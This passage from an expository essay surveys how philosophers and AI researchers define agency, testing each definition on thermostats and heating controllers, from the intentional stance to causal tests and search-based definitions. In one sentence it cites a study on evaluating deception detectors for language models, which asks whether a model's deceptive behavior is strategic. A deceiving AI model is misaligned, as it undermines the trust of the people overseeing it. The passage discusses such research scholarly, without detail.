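In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) replied that a concept one theorist finds unifying may be seen by another as shorthand for a "mere disjunction of tropisms", a list of automatic responses. He saw no point at which such a list becomes a real goal, and noted that even human engineers range from habit-bound to brilliant.

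Bennett agrees that belief is a matter of degree but insists that some things have no beliefs at all. He has the better argument about the on-off thermostat, because the rule "on at 19, off at 21" gives every prediction we could get by attributing beliefs to it, and gives them more exactly. Dennett's reply is stronger against applying Bennett's condition to systems with a better claim to belief, where it is often unclear how to count mechanisms.

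### How alignment researchers use the stance

Dennett's view appeals to people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, because it avoids arguments about whether a system is "really" an agent. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay written during a fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, proposes that researchers ask how much sense it makes to regard a particular system as an agent, given the information available, instead of debating whether AI systems will be agents.

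The essay also suggests that a system stops looking like an agent once we can predict its behavior better from its mechanics. Taken literally, this would make the thermostat an agent for its owner but not for an engineer, the reading Dennett wanted to discourage.

A more practical limitation is that the stance may work well in familiar conditions but fail in new ones. Someone who has watched the example room all winter might predict that the thermostat will always keep it at 20 °C, but that prediction would fail if a lamp were placed beside the sensor. The essay accepts that knowing how a system works inside is probably the best way to predict its behavior in unfamiliar conditions.

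Some researchers have given the intentional stance a mathematical form. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) defines what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, and leaves open whether a "true" agent must meet further conditions. It finds that a system can have more than one such interpretation. Its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), interprets a system's observable behavior without reference to its internal state. Orseau and colleagues instead calculate a probability that a system is an agent rather than a device.

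Researchers disagree about how much the stance's success proves. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) uses words like "belief" and "goal" where they are useful, to avoid exaggerated philosophical claims. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) goes further, arguing that if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, the usefulness of describing an AI system as an agent is good evidence that it is one. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, thinks people are right to deny that calculators have goals but finds the intentional stance increasingly useful for AI agents. Levine asks mathematicians to define goals and beliefs precisely enough that they can be measured. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, face a problem much like Bennett's: whether a language model's deceptive behavior is a strategy or a conditioned reflex. They too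 recommend changing the conditions to find out.

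## The view that an agent must adapt when its actions have different effects

Bennett recommended testing whether behavior comes from a goal or from a fixed mechanism by changing the conditions and seeing what happens. *Discovering Agents* uses this kind of test to define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

On this view, agents act for reasons. A firm sets a price because of the profit it expects, so it would probably change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues contrast the firm with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as a specially made plug would, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. They argue that a test based only on what a system actually does could wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

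The thermostat is a harder case than the rock because it responds to its surroundings. In a cold spell, it runs the heater for longer. But its switching rule stays the same, and to meet the definition, that rule would have to change if the thermostat's actions had different effects.

### The mouse and the cheese

Kenton and colleagues explain their test with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left.

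Three ordinary variables describe a single run, and each has a mechanism variable that sets how it behaves:

| Ordinary variable | Its mechanism variable |
|---|---|
| D, the direction the mouse chooses | the mouse's policy |
| X, the square where it ends up | the probability of not slipping, 0.75 |
| U, whether it gets the cheese | the probability that the cheese is on the right, 0.9 |

An experimenter can test whether one variable affects another by changing the first, holding all the others fixed, and checking whether the second responds. If the experimenter lowers the cheese probability from 0.9 to 0.1, going left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that is aware of the change will go left. The mouse will also go left if the experimenter instead lowers the ice probability from 0.75 to 0.25, because the ice then usually carries it the wrong way. The mechanisms for the ice and the cheese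 therefore both affect the mouse's policy.

Causal models usually assume that mechanisms don't affect each other. For example, temperature depends on altitude in the same way in every country, even if the countries' altitudes differ. A policy that responds to what happens further down the causal chain is an exception, and the test is meant to detect such exceptions.

Two further checks identify the goal. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If the experimenter makes the mouse's choice have no effect on its position, the mouse no longer has a reason to respond to where the cheese is. The second check rules out policies that change for unrelated reasons. Suppose installing a new heater lowers the supply voltage and shifts a thermostat's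 switching limits. The thermostat's policy changes, but it would have changed in the same way even if the thermostat's signals had no effect on the heater.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies every decision and goal in a system if five assumptions hold. One demanding assumption is that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes.

### The reversed heater

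Kenton and colleagues imagine changing a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat won't adapt to this change, so it isn't an agent by their definition.

Suppose the example room's 6 kW heater becomes a 6 kW cooler, with the outdoor temperature still at 0 °C. At 19 °C the on-off thermostat turns the cooler on, and the room starts to cool at 9.8 degrees an hour. The temperature never returns to 21 °C, so the thermostat never turns the cooler off. The room passes 0 °C after about two and a half hours and heads for −30 °C. With the thermostat disconnected, the room would have cooled only to 0 °C.

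*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* gives a thermostat partial credit for feedback and revision because it senses the effect of its own switching. In the reversed room, it senses the temperature falling but responds by keeping the cooler on.

A PID controller does no better. As the room cools, the error, its running total and its rate of change all make the controller increase the power until the cooler reaches its limit.

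A controller that only plans also fails the test. Suppose the swap happens at midnight, while MPC with a fixed model is holding the room at 16 °C. The room cools, so the planner turns to full power, which its model predicts will warm the room by 2.8 degrees an hour. Instead, the room cools by 9.2 degrees an hour. Each minute, the planner takes a new reading, finds the room colder than it predicted, and again chooses full power. By 7:00 the room is at about −19 °C. The readings clearly contradict the model, but the controller has no procedure for correcting it.

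Some controllers that adjust themselves also fail, because they adjust the wrong thing. The adaptive controller described earlier adjusts its estimate of the room's heat loss. Once the room had settled at −30 °C, the controller would divide 6 kW by −30 degrees and get an impossible heat loss of −0.2 kW per degree. Its proportional term would still call for full power.

A controller that re-estimates the effect of its actions can recover. Suppose it runs the cooler at full power for six minutes, starting at 19 °C. Its old model predicts a rise of about 0.2 degrees, but the room cools by about 1 degree, and heat loss to the outdoors accounts for only about 0.4 degrees of that. The controller can infer that the device is removing heat and leave it off. The room still cools to 0 °C because nothing in it can now produce heat. But on a 30 °C day, the same controller could hold the room at about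 20 °C by running the cooler for half an hour, then leaving it off for an hour.

The thermostat based on Ashby's homeostat also passes, though it has no model or plan. It reverses its rule when the room temperature leaves the range from 15 to 25 °C, so it turns the cooler off at 15 °C. This way of adapting is crude, because the same thermostat would turn off a working heater if it were −20 °C outside.

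*EcoNet* (2025) describes a simulated thermostat that started with no information about how a house's temperature behaves and had to learn it while the same 24 hours of input data repeated every day. By day 40 it kept the room as close to the target as a controller that had the correct model from the start. A reversed heater might be harder to learn about than an unfamiliar one, because a controller that had run for years would first have to unlearn its old model.

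### The thermostat and its designers

Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat's designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known about the reversed heater. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore does count as an agent. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

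Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, developed this idea in the comments on an online post about it, also titled *Discovering Agents*. He wrote that a thermostat inherits its agency from the people who designed it, much as a spinal reflex results from a "decision" by evolution. He contrasted these cases with what he tentatively called "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

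If the test includes the design process, it no longer distinguishes a thermostat from much simpler products. Suppose a plumber cuts a rubber plug to fit a pipe. The plug won't adapt to a wider pipe any more than the rock will. But the plumber would have cut a larger plug for a wider pipe, so the plug and the process that made it pass the test together, even though the plug has no sensor and does nothing.

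Roman Leventov, in a critique of *Discovering Agents*, objects that most readers think of agents as physical systems and will find it strange to call a system together with its creation process an agent. Leventov suggests "consequentialist" instead, since people already have their own ideas of what an agent is.

It seems more natural to say that the designers are agents and the thermostat is something they made. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) later supported this reading. It starts from a similar definition and deals with a loophole in it. If every outcome satisfies a goal equally well, any behavior is optimal for that goal, and even a rock counts as an agent that pursues it. The paper therefore calls something a non-trivial agent only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which rules out an on-off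 thermostat. It also proves, within its framework, that non-trivial agency can't first appear when we describe several parts as one whole. If the thermostat and its designers together are a non-trivial agent, that is presumably because the designers already were.

Stating how quickly a system adapts also makes the verdict clearer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Agency from a causal perspective* that a cold person can adapt by putting on a coat, whereas a species adapts by evolving warmer fur over many generations. Similarly, a manufacturer may adapt its thermostats to a new kind of heater over several years, but the thermostat on the wall doesn't adapt at all. These statements can both be true, but an occupant with a reversed heater needs to know that the thermostat on the wall won't adapt.

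### Policies that no longer change

The definition treats a frozen policy the same way as a thermostat. In reinforcement learning, Kenton and colleagues generally do not count the finished policy as an agent, but they do count the training process, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment.

The heat-pump controllers in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026) are a typical example. The researchers trained two policies for five million steps each on a fast, approximate model of a building, then tested them on a more detailed simulator. Training would have produced different policies if the researchers had reversed the heat pump's effect in the training model, but if they had reversed it only in the detailed simulator, the trained policies would have kept following the rules they had already learned.

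By this definition, a system can stop being an agent just because someone stops its learning. In *One Agent per Zone* (2026), a group of 15 heating and cooling controllers adapts for five years before the researchers freeze it for testing. The controllers stop being agents at that moment, because they would no longer adapt if their actions had different effects. This may seem odd, since for the next hour they would probably do much the same things whether or not they were frozen. One can infer little from this classification about how capable the frozen controllers are or how much damage they could do.

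"Frozen" is harder to interpret for large language models, because developers usually fix their parameters before release but the models still respond to new information in a conversation. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) adopts the definition from *Discovering Agents* and calls it "functional agency". A system must generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. The paper excludes thermostats because they don't adapt, but credits language models with "contextual" adaptation, which uses the conversation so far without changing the parameters.

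*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), which compares ways for language-model agents to learn on the job, shows that an agent's behavior can change without any change in its parameters. In one task in a simulated environment, agents that learned by updating their parameters looked around four times, while an agent that learned only from earlier experience in its context looked around twice. Learning in context didn't always make the agent more careful. In a database task, it submitted its answers immediately, while an agent that hadn't learned at all always ran a query first. These results don't directly test the definition, because the experiments didn't reverse the effects of the agents' actions.

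*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes learning in context from changes to a model's parameters, and adds that adaptation doesn't imply agency. A model can adjust its answers without permission or means to act on the outside world.

### Being aware of a change

The mouse changes its policy only if it is aware that the cheese has moved. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes that happen before a system selects its policy, which it can adapt to, from changes that happen afterward, which it can't. We can tell people about a change, but it is less clear what being aware of one would mean for other systems.

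Many real thermostats have a switch for choosing between heating and cooling. If the person who installs the cooler also flips this switch, the thermostat will turn the cooler on above 21 °C and off below 19 °C, which is the right policy. The thermostat passes the test if flipping the switch counts as making it aware of the change, but fails if this counts as redesigning it. Without a definition of awareness, one could also excuse any system that fails by saying it was unaware of the change.

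The paper's most precise answer is to repeat the situation many times and let the system learn about the change for itself. The experimenter keeps putting the mouse in the same squares, with the cheese now usually on the left, and observes its policy once it has finished learning. In the example room, each day could be one round. The cooler stays in place, nobody touches the switch, and the thermostat can use only its own readings. The on-off thermostat clearly fails this test.

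Repeated rounds also help with an objection from Ryan Carey, who had worked with Everitt on earlier causal models of agents. In the comments on *Discovering Agents*, Carey argued that we can't apply the definition to a physical system until we know what counts as its policy, and doubted that there is an objectively right way to decide this. Carey thought the paper did more to clarify how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to do it in practice.

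Whether a thermostat passes this test can depend on how we define its policy. Suppose we add a rule that if the room cools by a degree within ten minutes of the heater coming on, the thermostat treats the heater as a cooler from then on. We could define its policy as its complete set of rules, which never changes, so the thermostat fails. But if we define its policy as whatever it currently does at each temperature, the policy changes when the new rule is triggered, and the thermostat passes.

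Everitt replied that the paper should have given more prominence to an appendix that uses repeated rounds to separate the two kinds of variable. If each day is a round, the policy is how the thermostat responds to one day's readings. After the swap, the thermostat with the extra rule has a different policy from the second day on, so it passes. If it lost its memory every midnight, it would make the same mistake each day and correct it within ten minutes, so its policy for a whole day would never change and it would fail.

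The result therefore depends on how long a round is. A language model that starts every conversation afresh might fail if each conversation is a round, but pass if each round is a single step within a long conversation. Leventov similarly objects to the assumption that policies stay fixed within a round, because agents capable of reflection, including people, can change their policy in response to a single event.

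### The choice of variables

The test's result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge with the example of a thermometer. If the model includes the thermometer's blueprint, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint counts as the decision. Without the blueprint, the finished thermometer counts as the decision, because its makers would have made it differently if people measured temperature on another scale. The published version's abstract, in Kenton's *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, says that the method discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

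Abel and colleagues use this admission to argue that agency is always relative to a frame of reference. They make the same point about adaptation, citing the engineer Lotfi Zadeh's argument that every system is adaptive with respect to something. An on-off thermostat adapts whenever it turns on the heater if any change in output counts as adaptation, but it never adapts if only a change in its rule counts.

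This relativity doesn't make the result arbitrary. *Discovering Agents* specifies that the policy must change, and anyone who uses the same variables and round length can repeat the experiment and should get the same answer. In comments on the post accompanying the paper, Kenton expected that grouping variables more coarsely would change the number of agents but not whether the test finds any agency, though he had no proof. The thermometer example shows that we must also make a larger choice about whether the model includes the effects of the design process.

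*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticizes a related measure of goal-directedness that also uses a mouse and cheese. It asks whether the mouse wants that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An experimenter could swap in another kind of cheese to find out, but more such questions would always remain, so Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure. Their argument is stronger against naming a system's exact goal than against testing whether it adapts, because we can establish that a controller responds to a reversed heater without settling exactly what its goal is.

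Asked about the method's practicality, Everitt replied that its main value is conceptual and that researchers only need to be able to do the experiments in principle. He doesn't expect anyone to run an algorithm that lists all the agents in a building. This is a reasonable defense of the thermostat example, where everyone already knows how the experiments would turn out.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) make a different criticism in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*. They group *Discovering Agents* with approaches that model agents from the outside, and object that predicting behavior doesn't explain the mechanism that starts an action. The objection is only partly fair, because the test also establishes that the effects of an action cause the policy to change. But it doesn't show how, and Ashby's reversing switch and a planner that corrects its own model can both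 pass.

Passing a much wider range of tests would reveal more about a system's internal workings. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, one could recover a causal model of whatever affects a system's goal from its optimal policies for a large enough set of changes. A thermostat that can handle only a reversed heater reveals far less, and it needs just one extra switch to do so.

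## The view that an agent must search, plan or learn

A thermostat with a reversing switch can adapt to a reversed heater without having a model of the room or comparing alternatives. Researchers who think agency requires more than this look at how a system arrives at its actions. Some require it to search among options, others require it to have learned what to do, and others require it to make or change its own policy while it runs. An on-off thermostat meets none of these requirements, but a more complex controller can meet one and not another.

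### Searching among options

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The definition covers optimizers rather than agents, but it is meant to separate systems that pursue a goal from systems that merely serve a purpose. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it was a person who searched for a shape that would do so.

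An on-off thermostat, like the bottle cap, does not meet this definition. It has a setpoint, but it never compares what would happen with the heater on and with the heater off. Model predictive control (MPC) does meet the definition, because it searches through sequences of heater settings for the one that minimizes an objective function.

The search can be very small. Suppose a controller predicts the example room's temperature one minute ahead, once with the heater on and once with it off, and picks the setting that brings the room closer to 20 °C. When it is 0 °C outside, this controller turns the heater on below about 20.02 °C and off above it. The controller is an optimizer and a plain switch set to 20.02 °C is not, even though both would behave the same way in these conditions.

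Hubinger and his co-authors accept such results because they hold that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its behavior. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" and named Dennett's intentional stance as one alternative.

Explicit MPC is a harder case for the definition. Its stored table gives the same action as the planner in every situation the designer solved for, but it doesn't search. Hubinger and colleagues write that a model which learns the right output for each input separately can never be an optimizer, and by the same reasoning neither can the table. If agency required search, replacing the planner with the table would remove an agent from the house without any change the occupants could notice.

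A defender of this view can answer that the search did take place, but on the designer's computer. That is a fair account, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the heater will do tonight, since the prediction is the same for both devices.

The two devices come apart when something happens that the designer didn't prepare for, and this is the best reason to care about search. A system that searches only has to find a good action for the situation it is in, while a designer or a training process has to prepare for all of them. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. A training process has P bits of optimization to spend, where each bit halves the number of options that remain. It costs f(x) to produce a system that can do x bits of searching for itself, and the training process divides the remainder among N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. The optimization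 applied to each situation is then

- (P − f(x))/N + x.

If every bit of search at run time takes ten bits of training, so that f(x) = 10x, this equals P/N + x(1 − 10/N). Search is then worthwhile only with more than ten kinds of situation. They call this a toy model, but it fits the engineers' choice between the two forms of MPC. They also expect a limit on running time to favor answers worked out beforehand and a limit on program length to favor search.

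Still, whether a system searches does not reliably predict how well it will cope. When the heater was reversed, the planner in the example room searched every minute and froze the room because its model was wrong. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherently pursuing an objective, the behavior that worries them in advanced AI.

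A route planner on a phone raises the opposite problem because it searches for the fastest route, which makes it an optimizer, but it controls nothing. MPC would also control nothing if we disconnected it from the heater and had it show its schedule on a screen. The search would be unchanged, but the room would stay cold unless somebody followed the schedule.

Search is therefore not enough for agency if agents must act. One could require that an agent both search and use the result to control something, but then the route planner meets only the search requirement and the thermostat only the control requirement. The essay *Feedback is central to agency* gives priority to control. It groups thermostats and PID controllers with self-driving cars as systems that respond to what they sense, and treats optimizing over an internal simulation as "one very powerful special case".

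### Learning what a signal is good for

A thermostat turns on the heater because the temperature fell, and also because an electrician once connected it to the heater rather than the washing machine. The philosopher Fred Dretske called the drop in temperature the triggering cause and the electrician's work the structuring cause. Ludwig (1993) uses this example to explain the distinction in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*. Dretske thought that when we explain what people do by their reasons, we are giving structuring causes.

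On Dretske's account, a system acts only if its own learning structured it. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, states three conditions:

- Some internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of its environment.
- The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because of the correlation.

A bird that tries red pellets and likes them will come to peck whenever its visual system is in the state that red pellets produce. That state controls the pecking because of what it indicates, and the bird learned the connection from its own experience. A thermostat's metal strip also controls the heater because it indicates that the room is cold, but an engineer chose the strip for that reason, and the thermostat did not learn to connect cold with heating from anything that happened to it.

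Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning has to make the connection, when evolution or design could do it. The obvious reply is that plants and simple artifacts would then be agents. Dretske's example of a plant was the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change color at the height of summer, so it must have some internal state that tracks the season. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying, and it is circular, since it relies on the judgment that thermostats aren't agents, which it is supposed to justify. He adds that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew, then accepts Dretske's point without fully defending it.

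The learning requirement probably excludes too much. If one animal catches its first prey by an entirely innate routine, turning as the prey turns, and another acquired the same routine by practice, it would be strange to say that only the second one acts. Like learning, natural selection preserves a link between an internal state and a behavior because of what the state indicates, though it does so over generations. But if the innate hunter counts as an agent on these grounds, it is hard to exclude the scarlet gilia, and perhaps the thermostat, whose designer kept the link for the same reason. Anyone who wants to include the hunter and exclude the thermostat needs some other difference between them.

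Ludwig objects instead that we don't seem to be asking about people's distant past when we ask for their reasons. If you became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain what they did by what they wanted and believed. He also argues, against Dretske, that the bird's visual state already causes pecking by the time it acquires the job of indicating red pellets, so having that job can't explain why it causes pecking.

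### Reinforcement learners

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are also too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets all three. As it learned from labeled pictures, a pattern of activity correlated with pandas came to produce the label "panda" because of that correlation. But AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue any goal, and its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

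Butlin therefore requires learning that is sensitive to instrumental value, the value of an output as a step towards something else. The learning process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and it must work to increase some kind of feedback, such as reward, over a series of interactions. Reinforcement learning does both. In the example room, running the heater at 5:19 uses energy and brings no immediate benefit. Q-learning still comes to assign it a high value, and so produces a policy that heats early, because early heating leads to states from which the room can be warm at 7:00 and the credit for a warm room passes back from each step to the one before.

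This threshold divides controllers very differently from the search threshold. Model predictive control with a fixed model fails because a programmer supplied the model and the controller learned nothing. In Butlin's words, "Planners have little autonomy." A frozen policy from reinforcement learning passes because past learning still explains what it does, although *Discovering Agents* generally excludes such a policy because it would no longer adapt. A system trained on labeled examples to copy the frozen policy's actions also fails.

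An engineer could therefore have three identical tables of heater settings, one learned from rewards, one calculated from equations and one copied from the first by supervised learning, and only the first would be an agent. Butlin accepts this, because he holds that agency depends on a system's history as well as its present dispositions. He also says that a "swampman", an exact replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent straight away. Ludwig's example of a five-minute-old person suggests the opposite. The problem also arises when a company loads one learned table into a thousand thermostats. None of those thermostats did the learning, and it isn't obvious that a copy inherits the history of the original.

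The self-correcting timer is a hard case for Butlin's test. The timer learns from how late the room warms up, which depends on when it started the heater. But this feedback practically gives the timer the right answer (start 1 hour 41 minutes earlier), which is typical of supervised learning.

Butlin argues that language models trained only to predict the next word fail the test, because their outputs during training don't affect the inputs they receive next. He adds that further training by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps could supply what they lack.

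Search marks a higher grade of agency. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which also search forward with a model of their environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. The reinforcement learning controller in the Indiana house, which updated its model every night and planned a day ahead, seems to belong to this higher grade.

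### Authority to change one's own controller

Eslami and Yu define agency as authority over parts of one's own control architecture during operation. Besides the information I and the settings θ, their general control law (ignoring delays) has two more variables:

- u = π_α(I; θ, ζ).

Here α is the choice among several control laws, and ζ is the goal. A further variable, c, describes how the sensors, estimators, planners and controllers connect. A system has agency over whichever of θ, α, c and ζ it determines for itself, and the five levels add them in turn:

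| Level | What the system determines | Equation | In the example room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | θ, α, c and ζ are constant | on-off thermostat, MPC with a fixed model |
| 2 | its settings | dθ/dt = Φ(θ, I) | re-estimating the heat loss |
| 3 | which control law to use | α = Σ(I) | changing from PID to a planner when it expects a large error |
| 4 | how its parts connect | c = Ω_c(I, θ, α, c, ζ), updated in jumps | bringing in a weather forecast when it needs one |
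| 5 | its goal and overall design | dd/dt = Ω(I, d), where d = (ζ, α, c) | lowering its own setpoint to save energy |

Eslami and Yu call a system with a fixed control law "nonagentic", even though it sits at level 1 of a hierarchy of agency. They distinguish agency from autonomy, which is the ability to run without outside intervention. An on-off thermostat is therefore autonomous but has no agency, as is a planner with a fixed model, however far ahead it plans.

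A controller's level depends on how we describe it, as does the result of the test in *Discovering Agents*. If a thermostat with a motion sensor lowers its setpoint to 16 °C when nobody is home, it determines its own goal, which puts it on level 5. The same thermostat is on level 1 if we treat both setpoints as part of one fixed law.

The case for this definition comes from engineering. Controllers that are each stable on their own can become unstable if a system switches between them too often, and the danger grows if the system is also adjusting its settings. Eslami and Yu prove that, under certain assumptions, the system remains stable if the average time between switches is longer than

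- ln ν / (γ − Lρ).

Here γ is the rate at which errors die away when the settings are fixed, Lρ is the most that adaptation can reduce this rate, and ν limits how much a switch can set the system back. If adaptation halves the rate, the system must wait twice as long between switches. Delays and changes of goal also reduce the rate. In a simulation without adaptation, the formula gave a minimum wait of 1.30 seconds, and the system became unstable at about 1.2 seconds.

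An engineer who has shown that a fixed controller is safe must prove its safety again once it can rewrite itself, so a word for the difference is useful. This doesn't show that a thermostat which re-estimates its heat loss has anything else in common with a person.

### Generating a policy

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, gives a stricter definition, in which an agent has a goal G, a memory M, an interface E to its environment, and a policy generator Π that works out courses of action while the system runs. Foster uses this definition to exclude Kubernetes operators, programs that compare the state of a group of computers with a desired state and apply known corrections rather than working out a course of action. A thermostat works in much the same way and fails the definition for the same reason.

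Foster describes a continuum from fixed procedures through adjustable policies and planners to open-ended policy generators, and reserves "agency" for the far end. Adaptive controllers don't qualify, because they only adjust numbers within a law whose structure is fixed, though Eslami and Yu would credit them with some agency. MPC doesn't qualify either, because an engineer wrote the equation for the room, listed the heater's possible settings and defined the objective, so the controller only has to search. A system that qualified might start from a request to keep the baby's room comfortable without a large bill, then find out which devices in the house it could use and what each one does.

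Foster draws the line there because engineers can inspect a fixed policy before anyone uses it, however complicated its effects, but if a system will write its policy later, they can examine only the process that will generate it.

It is less clear that the policy doesn't exist beforehand. Foster concedes that a large AI model is a fixed function while it runs. In principle, one could list its response to every possible history, just as explicit MPC lists the planner's response to every temperature. Nobody could write or read such a list, so the distinction still holds in practice, but it then depends on how much people can inspect rather than on a difference in kind.

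### Deliberation and responsibility

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* defends a threshold for agency based on how people make decisions. An agent must be able to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely results of alternative actions, and reliably carry out the action with the highest expected utility. In the paper's example, someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus values the exercise at +5 and getting wet at −10. If the chance of rain is 0.8, walking has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3, so the bus is better if its expected utility is above −3.

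The paper notes that Russell and Norvig's textbook places thermostats among "simple reflex agents" and reserves a higher category for systems that compare outcomes by their utility. The paper defends a standard for agency close to that higher category. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) similarly holds that the essential property of agency is the ability to model what would happen if one acted in various ways. Model predictive control (MPC) does this when it compares starting the heater at 5:19 with starting it an hour earlier, though it is debatable whether it has built its own model of the world when an engineer supplied the equation.

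Explicit MPC is a problem here as well. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* responds to cases like it by arguing that a lookup table could replace deliberation only in a simple environment, because the table would need an entry for every combination of circumstances. If the example room's table had to allow for six hourly forecasts, each rounded to one of 30 temperatures, it would need 729 million versions. But the example room is a simple environment, so by the paper's own argument a table is enough there. The paper also accepts that, outside quantum physics, the difference between deliberating and looking up an answer is a matter of degree.

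The paper's main argument for this threshold is that the threshold describes the kind of agency people have when they deliberate, which accounts of moral responsibility usually presuppose. On one such account, responsible agents must be able to recognize and respond to reasons for or against their actions. The paper also cites an experiment in which people's sense of agency was strongest when they had alternatives with different outcomes. The experiment concerns when people feel like agents, so it isn't evidence about which systems are agents.

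Deliberation may be necessary for responsibility, but it isn't sufficient. A model predictive controller that lets the bedroom get cold to save money has compared the alternatives and picked the one with the lowest cost, but the occupants would still blame whoever chose the cost function.

### Which threshold to use

The thresholds disagree about most of the controllers more complex than a thermostat:

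| Controller | Searches (Hubinger and colleagues) | Learned from the effects of its outputs (Butlin) | Changes its own settings (Eslami and Yu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-off thermostat | no | no | no |
| Explicit MPC | no | no | no |
| Frozen learned policy | no | yes | no |
| MPC with a fixed model | yes | no | no |
| Adaptive controller | no | unclear | yes |
| Reinforcement learner in the Indiana house | yes | yes | yes |

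It is unclear whether the adaptive controller passes Butlin's test, because it learns from how its heating affects the room but has no measure of success over a series of steps. None of the six makes policies in Foster's open-ended sense.

Any of these thresholds excludes the on-off thermostat. For the other controllers, the choice of threshold should depend on what we want to know. To explain why a stored table specifies full power below 17.8 °C an hour before 7:00, we need its history, and Dretske and Butlin are right that practice and calculation are different explanations. But that history is little help in predicting what the controller will do next, because a calculated table with the same entries would produce the same behavior as a learned one.

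Knowing whether a controller can still plan or learn helps predict how it will handle something new. A planner can change its schedule when electricity prices change, and a controller that is still learning can correct for a leaking window. A stored table can respond only to changes that its inputs already cover.

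## The view that an agent needs goals and a boundary of its own

The reinforcement learning controller in the Indiana house could search, learn and change its own settings, but it lost nothing when the house got cold and the occupants were uncomfortable. Some philosophers and biologists think having something to lose matters more to agency than how a controller selects its actions. On their view, an agent is a system that keeps itself going, and its goals are its own because its continued existence depends on meeting them. A bacterium can meet this standard, but even a sophisticated thermostat does not.

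### Three conditions and a bacterium

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, complain that most definitions of an agent rely on words like "action" and "goal" that themselves need defining. They start from a loose description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. They draw three conditions from it:

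- **Individuality:** The system marks itself off from its surroundings and doesn't need an observer to do so.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** The system is a source of activity, and outside forces don't merely push it around.
- **Normativity:** The system regulates its activity by norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

They hold that an agent must meet all three, and that anything which does is an agent. Their examples show how a system can meet some and not others:

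| Case | Individual | Source of the activity | Norm of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | yes | no | yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes |

The kitten is much like the people in a heated room. Its body has to stay within a certain temperature range, but its mother keeps it warm.

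The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. Its runs are longer where there is more food, so on average it moves towards the food. It senses only changes in concentration over time, not its own position, and its control mechanism is hardly more advanced than a thermostat's.

The important difference is that the bacterium's metabolism uses food to rebuild the membrane and chemical machinery that keep the metabolism going. Without food, all of this breaks down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define an individual as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. The environment is whatever lies outside the network but affects it and is affected by it. Norms follow from the same facts, since food keeps the network going and poison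 destroys it, whatever an observer thinks.

The definition doesn't require life. The network could consist of habits or patterns of brain activity. This helps explain human goals that have little to do with survival. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, develop this idea by treating goals as temporary constraints on behavior, nested within a larger organization that maintains itself.

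### Applying the conditions to a thermostat

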